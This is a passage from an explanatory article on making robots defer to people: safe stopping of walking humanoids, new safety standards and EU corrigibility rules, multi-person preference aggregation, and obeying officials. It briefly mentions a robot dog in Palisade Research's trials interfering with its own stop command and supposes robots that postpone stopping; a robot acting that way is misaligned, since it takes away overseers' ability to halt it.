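Discarding the queued movements is safe for an arm fixed to a table, but it can make a robot in mid-stride fall, because the queue contains the step that would keep it upright.

A simple model treats the robot as a single mass balanced on a leg. To come to rest, the robot has to put its foot ahead of its centre of mass by a distance of

speed × √(height of the centre of mass / g)

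where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². Roboticists call this spot the *capture point*. With the centre of mass 1 m above the floor, the square root is 0.32 seconds, so a robot walking at 1 m/s has to step 32 cm ahead. If its foot reaches only 15 cm in front of its centre of mass, it can stop without another step only below about 0.47 m/s.

A load makes stopping harder. Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 284 pounds and can lift 50 pounds, according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). If a robot of that weight held a 50-pound box 40 cm in front of itself without leaning back, the combined centre of mass would move forward by 6 cm, leaving only 9 cm of foot ahead of it. The highest speed from which the robot could stop without taking a step would then fall to about 0.28 m/s.

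A category 0 stop cuts the power, so the robot can't even take a step to keep its balance. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, the technology chief of the safety company FORT Robotics, points out that cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe but leaves a walking humanoid unable to catch itself. The fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. If Digit 5's centre of mass dropped by 0.8 m, the fall would release about 1,000 joules, whereas the arm in the earlier contact-limit example carried about one joule at its maximum safe speed.

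A category 1 stop is the obvious alternative. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes one on an earlier Digit, whose emergency stop kept the motors powered until the robot could halt without falling over. The robot still needs a posture it can hold once the power goes off, so it might crouch or kneel, which lowers its centre of mass and lets it rest on more of its body.

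Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, responds to people nearby without anyone pressing a button. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. It can also move out of the way or stand still, and Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the choice depends on the kind of human presence it detects. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) adds that the robot gives visual and audible signals before it moves, but that humanoids with legs remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels.

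A robot that has to kneel after halting must notice people from farther away. Suppose it needs the 1.3 m from the earlier example to halt, and then 1.5 seconds to kneel. A person walking toward it covers 2.4 m while it kneels. Until it has finished, it could also fall on anyone within its own height, about 1.8 m, so the 0.2 m margin included in the 1.3 m has to grow to 1.8 m. The robot would have to notice the person 5.3 m away. If the person comes round a corner 2 m away, they will reach the robot while it is still kneeling down.

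Sensors outside the robot could give it more warning. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors, and on a handheld pendant that lets a person stop the robot. But the Machinery Regulation requires that a failed wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation, so a robot that relies on a camera above a corner has to slow down whenever it loses the signal.

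A robot can also retreat if it detects that the space behind it is clear. It can put down its load if there is a surface within reach, which makes sense for a pan of hot oil but takes too long if someone is about to walk into the robot. A robot supporting a person should usually hold its position or lower them slowly onto the nearest seat. None of these responses works if the battery or a leg motor fails, so a designer also has to consider how the robot would fall. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, identifies control that can tolerate hardware failures and falls as a recent line of research.

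In all of these responses, the robot keeps moving after someone has told it to stop. It can still be deferring to that person, as long as the movement only brings it to rest. But a robot that judged for itself when it was ready to stop could put off stopping indefinitely. The designer should therefore fix the stopping movements in advance, run them outside the learned model, and set a time limit for each.

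Bivans goes further and wants safety systems to account for a robot's speed, the floor's friction and the density of people nearby, so that the robot can slow down or change course instead of stopping. This would avoid many needless stops. However, his company sells such systems, and a controller that weighs all these factors is harder to verify than one that only cuts the power.

### Rules for balancing robots

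The existing standards weren't written for robots that can fall over. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a proposal for a new standard, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, that ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* lists stability as the top safety concern for humanoids and calls for agreed measures of stability and rules for how a robot should behave when it loses balance.

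The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. ISO had sent it to committee members for comment (stage 30.20 of its process) and had announced no later stage by early December. According to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard would be published around mid-2028. Agility expects to give its first customers access to Digit 5 about a year earlier.

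The draft covers legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, not to homes. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls throughout, and the hazards of dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into particular applications. ISO 13482 covers some robots outside industry, and a working draft, ISO 25874, sets out requirements common to service and industrial robots.

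China may set rules for humanoids in homes sooner. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that the industry ministry opened a consultation in December on plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety. Another, on ethical design, would require a user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. It is planned because humanoids are spreading into home companionship, elder care and childcare. The consultation is about whether to draw up these standards, so the detailed requirements are still to come.

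The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027, comes close to legally requiring corrigibility. Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III, if a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and is designed to work with some autonomy, it must be possible "at all times" to correct it so that it remains inherently safe. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space.

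The same section contains rules for machines in general. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command, which would rule out interference like that of the robot dog in Palisade Research's trials. No object the machine is holding may fall, so a gripper that drops the mug when the power goes off would be a problem. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. However, under the annex, if the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet every objective, the design has to come as close as possible.

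The right to correct a machine is narrower than what researchers call corrigibility. It concerns safety, so it would not help someone whose robot keeps choosing a slow but harmless route. The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving". A robot that updates its weights after every push probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether the term covers a network whose weights developers froze before sale, as they do with most current models. Some home robots may fall outside the regulation because it excludes household appliances covered by other EU rules on electrical or radio equipment.

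Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, explain that an amendment in May 2026 removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that would show the driver why. The Machinery Regulation does require some self-evolving machines to keep data on safety decisions for a year, but only so that national authorities can check compliance. That provision would not give the driver a right to see the data.

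### Staying where a stop is safe

A well-designed stop is useless if the robot is already in a position from which it can't work. A deferential robot therefore has to stay in *stoppable states*, meaning states from which its stopping movement would end safely if it began now. It can do this by checking each short stretch of motion before carrying it out:

1. The robot predicts where it will be at the end of the stretch, and how fast it will be moving.
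2. It simulates a stop from there, including any need to crouch or lower a load, while people nearby move as fast as the designer thinks possible.
3. If the simulated stop ends safely, the robot carries out the stretch and stores the stop for later use.
4. If not, it carries out the last stop it stored.

If the robot starts at rest and its predictions are right, it can always stop safely. This approach is simpler than the reachability analysis described earlier, which considers every way a robot could stay safe. It is also more cautious, because it rejects states from which the robot could dodge a person but not stop in time.

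The table shows what this means for speed, using the walking person, braking rate and margin from the earlier example.

| Robot's speed | Time to move 1 m | Distance needed if the robot reacts in 0.1 s | Distance needed if it reacts in 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | – | 0.36 m | 1.80 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 4 s | 0.56 m | 2.22 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 2 s | 0.78 m | 2.67 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1 s | 1.30 m | 3.64 m |

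With a fast stop path, the robot can work 80 cm from a passer-by at half its full speed. If it depends on the slow model, it can't move while someone is within 1.8 m. Even with the fast stop path, the robot can't hand anyone a mug under this rule, because it would have to come closer than 36 cm. For the last part of the delivery, it has to move slowly and gently enough that contact would do no harm.

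Requiring a robot to always be able to stop safely also makes it less useful. It can't run, jump or throw near people, because these actions all include moments when no safe stop exists. A robot that kneels for passers-by would lose a sixth of its working time if kneeling and getting up took ten seconds and someone passed once a minute. It might also block an aisle while it knelt, much as the stalled driverless cars blocked streets.

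The usual alternative is to keep people away. Earlier Digit models had to work behind barriers. Agility's business chief, Daniel Diez, told Claims Journal that this was unworkable for 150 robots in one warehouse if each needed a 10-by-20 enclosure. Assuming he meant feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet, about 2,800 square metres. A robot that slows down or kneels when someone approaches may be the more productive choice.

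Suppose the coffee arm can stop without a spill only if it carries the mug more slowly, which adds three seconds and loses 1.5 points. Stopping is then worth 0 again, and waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.8 × 8.5 = 6.8. At full speed, stopping would spill the coffee, so the robot can do no better than the 4 points it gets by acting. But if it becomes 99% sure that the person approves, acting at full speed is worth 9.7 and the slower delivery only 8.4. A robot that set its own speed this way would give up its ability to stop safely as it grew more confident. So the speed limit belongs in the safety layer, where the robot's confidence can't change it.

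## Several people in one space

So far, the coffee arm has mostly served one person. In a shared office, it also works beside colleagues who didn't order coffee. It may belong to an employer, and a remote operator may take over when it gets stuck. These people can want different things, and they don't all have the same right to decide what the arm does.

Safety limits should protect everyone in the room equally. The roles differ in what the robot should learn from each person and which of their instructions it should follow. One reasonable division is:

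| Role | What the robot should learn from them | What it should obey |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, who is responsible for the arm | Standing rules, such as who may use it and where | Changes to those rules, within the safety limits |
| Current user, who asked for the coffee | Their preferences about the delivery | Instructions about the task, within the owner's rules |
| Bystander, such as a colleague in the next seat | How near and how fast the arm can move before it bothers them | Stops, and requests to slow down or keep away |
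| Remote operator | How to carry out a movement, but not what the user likes | Motion commands while they have control |
| Official, such as a firefighter | Little or nothing | Lawful orders, even against the user's wishes |

One person can have several roles, and roles can change. A colleague who asks for a coffee becomes the user for that delivery.

A robot that mixes up the roles can learn the wrong preferences. Suppose the arm is 95% sure that the user prefers the detour, which passes close to a colleague's shoulder. The colleague twice pushes the arm toward the straight route. If the robot treats these pushes as the user's corrections, its confidence falls to 72% at β = 1, although the user has done nothing. Sensors in the joints measure a push but can't identify who gave it, so the robot needs a camera or some other way to tell people apart. It also needs to keep a separate belief about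 each person. It can then satisfy both people by taking a detour that leaves more room around the shoulder.

### Who may stop the robot and who may direct it

In this division, a bystander can stop the arm but can't send it anywhere. The main argument is that the person in danger is often the first to notice, and a needless stop usually does less harm than a bad instruction. Someone who sees a mug tipping over their keyboard should be able to stop the arm without proving that they are an authorised user.

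However, needless stops become more common as more people get a stop button. Suppose each person stops 5% of good deliveries for no reason and misses half of the bad ones, independently of the others. In the off-switch example, acting without waiting was worth 4 points. The table shows what waiting is worth, depending on how many people can stop the arm and whether the user can restart it with a word. If the user can restart it, a needless stop loses 1 point instead of 10.

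| People who can stop the arm | Value of waiting if a stop ends the delivery | Value of waiting if the user can restart it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 7.5 |

Letting anyone stop the robot works much better when stops are easy to undo. But the user shouldn't be able to restart the arm while a colleague's hand is still in the way, so the safety layer has to check that the path is clear before the arm moves again.

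Stops can also become a way of giving directions. If the arm can put a mug in three places, someone who stops it on the way to two of them has chosen the third. In public, strangers might stop a delivery robot for fun. The robot could report repeated stops to its owner, but ignoring them would be dangerous because the next one might be genuine. A bystander may also stop a robot without realising that it is supporting a patient's weight. These are good reasons to control what a stop does and who can lift it, but weaker reasons to limit who can request one, as long as the request starts a safe stopping movement and doesn't simply cut the power.

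### When a go-between relays the user's wishes

In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) tested a setup in which one person stopped a robot and another directed it. A resident watched a robot arm pack objects into a container. When the resident held up an open palm, the arm stopped and a remote expert took over with a handheld controller. The resident told the expert where to put the object, and the expert released it once the resident was satisfied. In other trials, a voice program replaced the expert. The resident gave one spoken instruction, such as "5 cm to the left of Object 1", and the program calculated a position from its keywords.

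Twelve people tried both go-betweens on three tasks: using a soft object to protect a fragile one from a heavy one, packing objects tightly or loosely, and grouping objects of the same kind. After each correction, the researchers rearranged the other objects to see whether the robot could apply the same preference to the new arrangement.

People used fewer words with the voice program than with the expert, and the difference was significant for protection and grouping. For packing density and grouping, the corrected placements were equally good with the expert and the program, to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study couldn't establish this for protection. Eight of the twelve participants found the two equally easy to use, but five considered the expert more reliable, while only three considered the program more reliable.

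After the rearrangement, grouping scores fell significantly with the voice program but not with the expert. Kotapati and colleagues suggest that a fixed direction and distance don't fully capture an instruction like "group it with Object 2". But the robot stored the expert's corrections in the same form, so this can't be the whole explanation.

A go-between also changes what the robot can learn about the resident. The robot recorded the object's final position, which reflected both the resident's wish and the expert's habits and judgement of what the gripper could do. If an expert always leaves a 2 cm gap, the robot may conclude that every resident likes one. The voice program has no such habits, but it can pass on only the wishes that fit its vocabulary. The study used a single expert, and its "fragile" object had the same shape and weight as the others, so it is weak evidence of how well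 either go-between would protect someone's real belongings.

### Combining conflicting wishes

If two people with equal standing want different things, the robot needs a rule for combining their wishes. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the assistance game to a robot that serves several people, each with a private reward function. An obvious rule, choosing the option with the highest total reward across everyone, gives people a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

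Suppose the arm has to place a shared coffee pot on a table. The user wants it 30 cm from the left end, and a colleague wants it at 60 cm. Each person's loss grows with the square of the pot's distance from their favourite spot, so they lose 1 point at 10 cm, 4 points at 20 cm and 9 points at 30 cm. The total loss is smallest at 45 cm, where each loses 2.25 points.

If the colleague claims to want the pot at 90 cm, the robot puts it at 60 cm, where the colleague actually wants it. The user can respond by claiming 0 cm, but the colleague can then claim 120 cm, and the pot stays at 60 cm. The user now loses 9 points and the colleague loses nothing, so the total loss has doubled from 4.5 to 9. The colleague wins only because the table leaves more room to exaggerate on that side.

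A theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 limits how far any rule can fix this. A rule is *straightforward* if each person has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem to robots that learn from several people's demonstrations. If people care much more about what the robot does later than about the demonstrations themselves, a straightforward rule that involves no randomness must either restrict the robot to two possible trajectories or let a single person decide. Randomness doesn't help much, because a straightforward rule then has to be a lottery between similar kinds of rule.

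The theorem assumes that people could have any preferences. Some problems with a narrower range of preferences do have a solution. If three people each want the pot as near as possible to their own spot, the robot can choose the middle of the three positions they ask for, and nobody gains by exaggerating. Economists also design systems in which people pay for the effect their claims have on others, but payments would be out of place in deciding where to put the coffee.

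People can also benefit from exaggerating when they demonstrate their preferences. In a simulated grid, a program calculated the best demonstration for someone who valued two features almost equally and a third not at all. An honest demonstration was best if the other person cared only about one of the first two features, but a misleading one was better if the other person cared only about the third.

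### Making people act on their stated preferences

People have less reason to mislead the robot if they have to live with what they demonstrate. Fickinger and colleagues write each person's total reward as

α × value of their own demonstrations + (1 − α) × value of what the robot then does

where α is the weight of the demonstrations. (It is unrelated to the step size in the rule for learning from pushes.) Suppose the user and the colleague take turns placing the pot themselves before the robot takes over. If the colleague puts it at 90 cm to mislead the robot, they lose 9 points that day, because the pot really is in the wrong place for them. The table shows how far it pays the colleague to exaggerate if the user stays honest.

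| Days the colleague places the pot | Days the robot places it | Colleague's best exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (they only state a wish) | Any number | 30 cm |
| 5 | 50 | 21 cm |
| 5 | 5 | 6 cm |
| 25 | 5 | 1.4 cm |

In this example, the colleague always exaggerates at least slightly, because they lose almost nothing by telling a very small lie. The exaggeration can disappear if people choose between a few distinct options. Suppose the pot can stand in three marked spots. The colleague's favourite is worth 0.6 points to them and the next best 0.4. The robot treats each person's most frequent choice as their vote and uses the spot with the most votes. To change their vote, the colleague has to pick another spot at least half the time, which means at least four of the seven turns. They lose at least 0.2 points each time, or at least 0.8 in total, which is more than the 0.6 they could possibly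 gain when the robot then places the pot once.

The proof is less useful if the robot takes over for a long time. If it will place the pot 100 times, each person must take more than 600 turns for the same reasoning to hold. Some manipulation remains possible when the demonstrations matter only as much as the robot's later actions. For three people and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that one ninth of the possible combinations of preferences allow manipulation when people announce their votes but not when they demonstrate them.

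Even when people choose honestly, the robot can fail to learn the best compromise. Suppose the spots near the user, in the middle and near the colleague are worth 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 to the user, and 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50 to the colleague. The middle spot has the highest total, 0.90 compared with 0.55 for either end. But if neither person makes mistakes, each always picks their own end, and the robot never learns that both would be nearly as happy with the middle. Noisily rational people would reveal more, because they would often pick the middle by mistake. One method in the paper carries out a person's choice only if they haven't made it before, which gives them a reason to reveal their second and third choices.

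These results come from proofs and simple simulations, and they assume that different people's rewards are comparable, with each person's values adding up to the same total. A robot that treated the user and a bystander this way would give them equal say, which may be wrong if the user ordered the coffee and the bystander is just sitting nearby.

### A few reward functions for many people

A company that makes robots for thousands of customers has to combine preferences on a larger scale. It could train a separate controller for each customer, but it would need a lot of feedback from each one and would have to test every controller. That testing can be a heavy burden for regulated products such as medical exoskeletons. A single controller would be easier to test but would not reflect differences between customers' preferences.

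Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, suggest a compromise called PREC, which trains a small number of controllers for groups of similar people:

1. A network learns to predict how the robot's state will change from one step to the next, using recordings from all users but none of their opinions. This gives the method a compact description of motion.
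2. The company chooses how many groups it wants, and each group gets its own reward function based on that description.
3. Each user labels some motions as good or bad. The method assigns them to the group whose reward function best explains their labels.
4. It retrains each reward function on its group's labels. Other people's labels count at 5% of the normal weight, which stops a small group's reward function from fitting a few labels too closely.
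5. It repeats the last two steps eight times, then trains one controller for each group.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking robots with 30 programmed users. Each user gave different weights to three features, such as stability, direction and speed, and called a motion good if its weighted score was above 0.5. Each user labelled 50 or 100 motions, depending on the robot.

With three or five groups, PREC gave higher average scores than a single shared controller or individual controllers for each user. This largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. But in another test on one robot, individual controllers had the highest average score once each user supplied 500 labels. PREC is therefore most useful when people give little feedback or a company can maintain only a few controllers.

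The averages hide large differences between users. The next table gives PREC's scores, averaged over versions with two, three and five groups.

| Simulated robot | All 30 users | Worst-off nine users |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.574 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.585 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.481 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.165 |

On Ant, the worst-off nine users scored far below 0.5, the level at which they would have called a motion good, while the other 21 averaged about 0.60. The worst-off are probably those whose preferences differ most from the rest of their group, although some may have wanted motions that the robot couldn't learn from its data. PREC was not always better for them. In the further test, a single shared controller did best or nearly best for the worst-off users when everyone gave only a few labels.

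The test involved no real people or physical robots. Grouping also doesn't resolve a conflict between people in the same room. If the user belongs to a group that likes fast deliveries and the colleague to one that likes the arm to keep its distance, the arm still has to choose how to move.

### Obeying officials

Officials can have authority over a robot without owning or using it. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

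California's DMV banned Waymo from freeways because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and the problem continued after Waymo made changes. The order covers only California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

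Nobody was hurt, and Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Those figures cover the harm that cars cause, but an official also needs to know that a car will stay out of a closed road, because a car with an excellent crash record could still endanger a road crew that relies on the closure.

The car can mistake an order for an obstacle. Patrol cars running a traffic break look much like slow traffic, which a planner designed to save time will usually try to pass. Learning the passenger's preferences more accurately wouldn't help, since the passenger may want to get past the patrol cars too. The car has to recognise the order and give it priority over the trip.

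California has also created an electronic way for officials to give orders to autonomous vehicle fleets. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules, which the DMV adopted in April. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. One such order can reach every car at once, avoiding the kind of queue of individual questions that built up during the San Francisco power cut.

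But at 65 miles an hour, a car travels just over two miles in two minutes, so an electronic order can't replace a signal from an officer on the road. Signals on the road are easier to fake, though, because a company can check who sent an electronic order. As with stops by bystanders, a designer could have the car hold back for anyone who appears to be an official but require better proof before it follows an order to go somewhere unusual.

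### Consent to being touched

The person a robot touches may not be the one who gave it instructions. Under the ethics standard that China's industry ministry is planning for humanoids, the user would decide whether to allow intimate contact and would have to confirm it. The public can comment on the plan from 3 to 9 December, Zhou and Zhang report.

Such a rule would override much of the reasoning that robots use elsewhere. A robot that is 99% sure someone wants a hug would usually gain little by asking. If nobody had pushed it away before, it could count that as evidence of approval. Under the planned standard, neither its confidence nor the lack of past rejections would be enough without confirmation.

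The "user" of a robot could mean the person who instructs it or the person it acts on. If a woman tells a robot to wash her elderly father, her confirmation shouldn't replace his. He also has to be able to withdraw it, and if he has dementia, he may not be able to give it reliably.

The standard would also limit what robots can remember about people. According to *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026), robots would need informed consent and automatic safeguards in private settings, and would have to encrypt biometric data and delete stored data within set periods. This could make it harder to keep a separate belief about each person, because a robot that recognises people by their faces needs biometric data, and a bystander may never have agreed to its collection.

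A second Chinese ministry has already issued guidelines for robot developers. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robots must allow manual intervention and transfer of control, so that people can suspend, adjust or end their operation. The guidelines also call on developers to prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation in robots for children, older people and people with disabilities.

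ISO is revising ISO 13482, its 12-year-old safety standard for personal care robots. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee said in May that the revision was moving into final approval. The revision covers how to identify hazards, assess risks and describe intended uses. Lee criticizes it for having no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from how people and robots react to each other.

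Part of the problem is deciding whose behaviour counts as normal. Lee points out that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. Suppose a robot arm lets go of a mug once the person has gripped it and held still for half a second. A test with healthy young adults might find this safe, but someone with a tremor may never hold still that long, and someone with a weak grip may hold still and then drop the mug.
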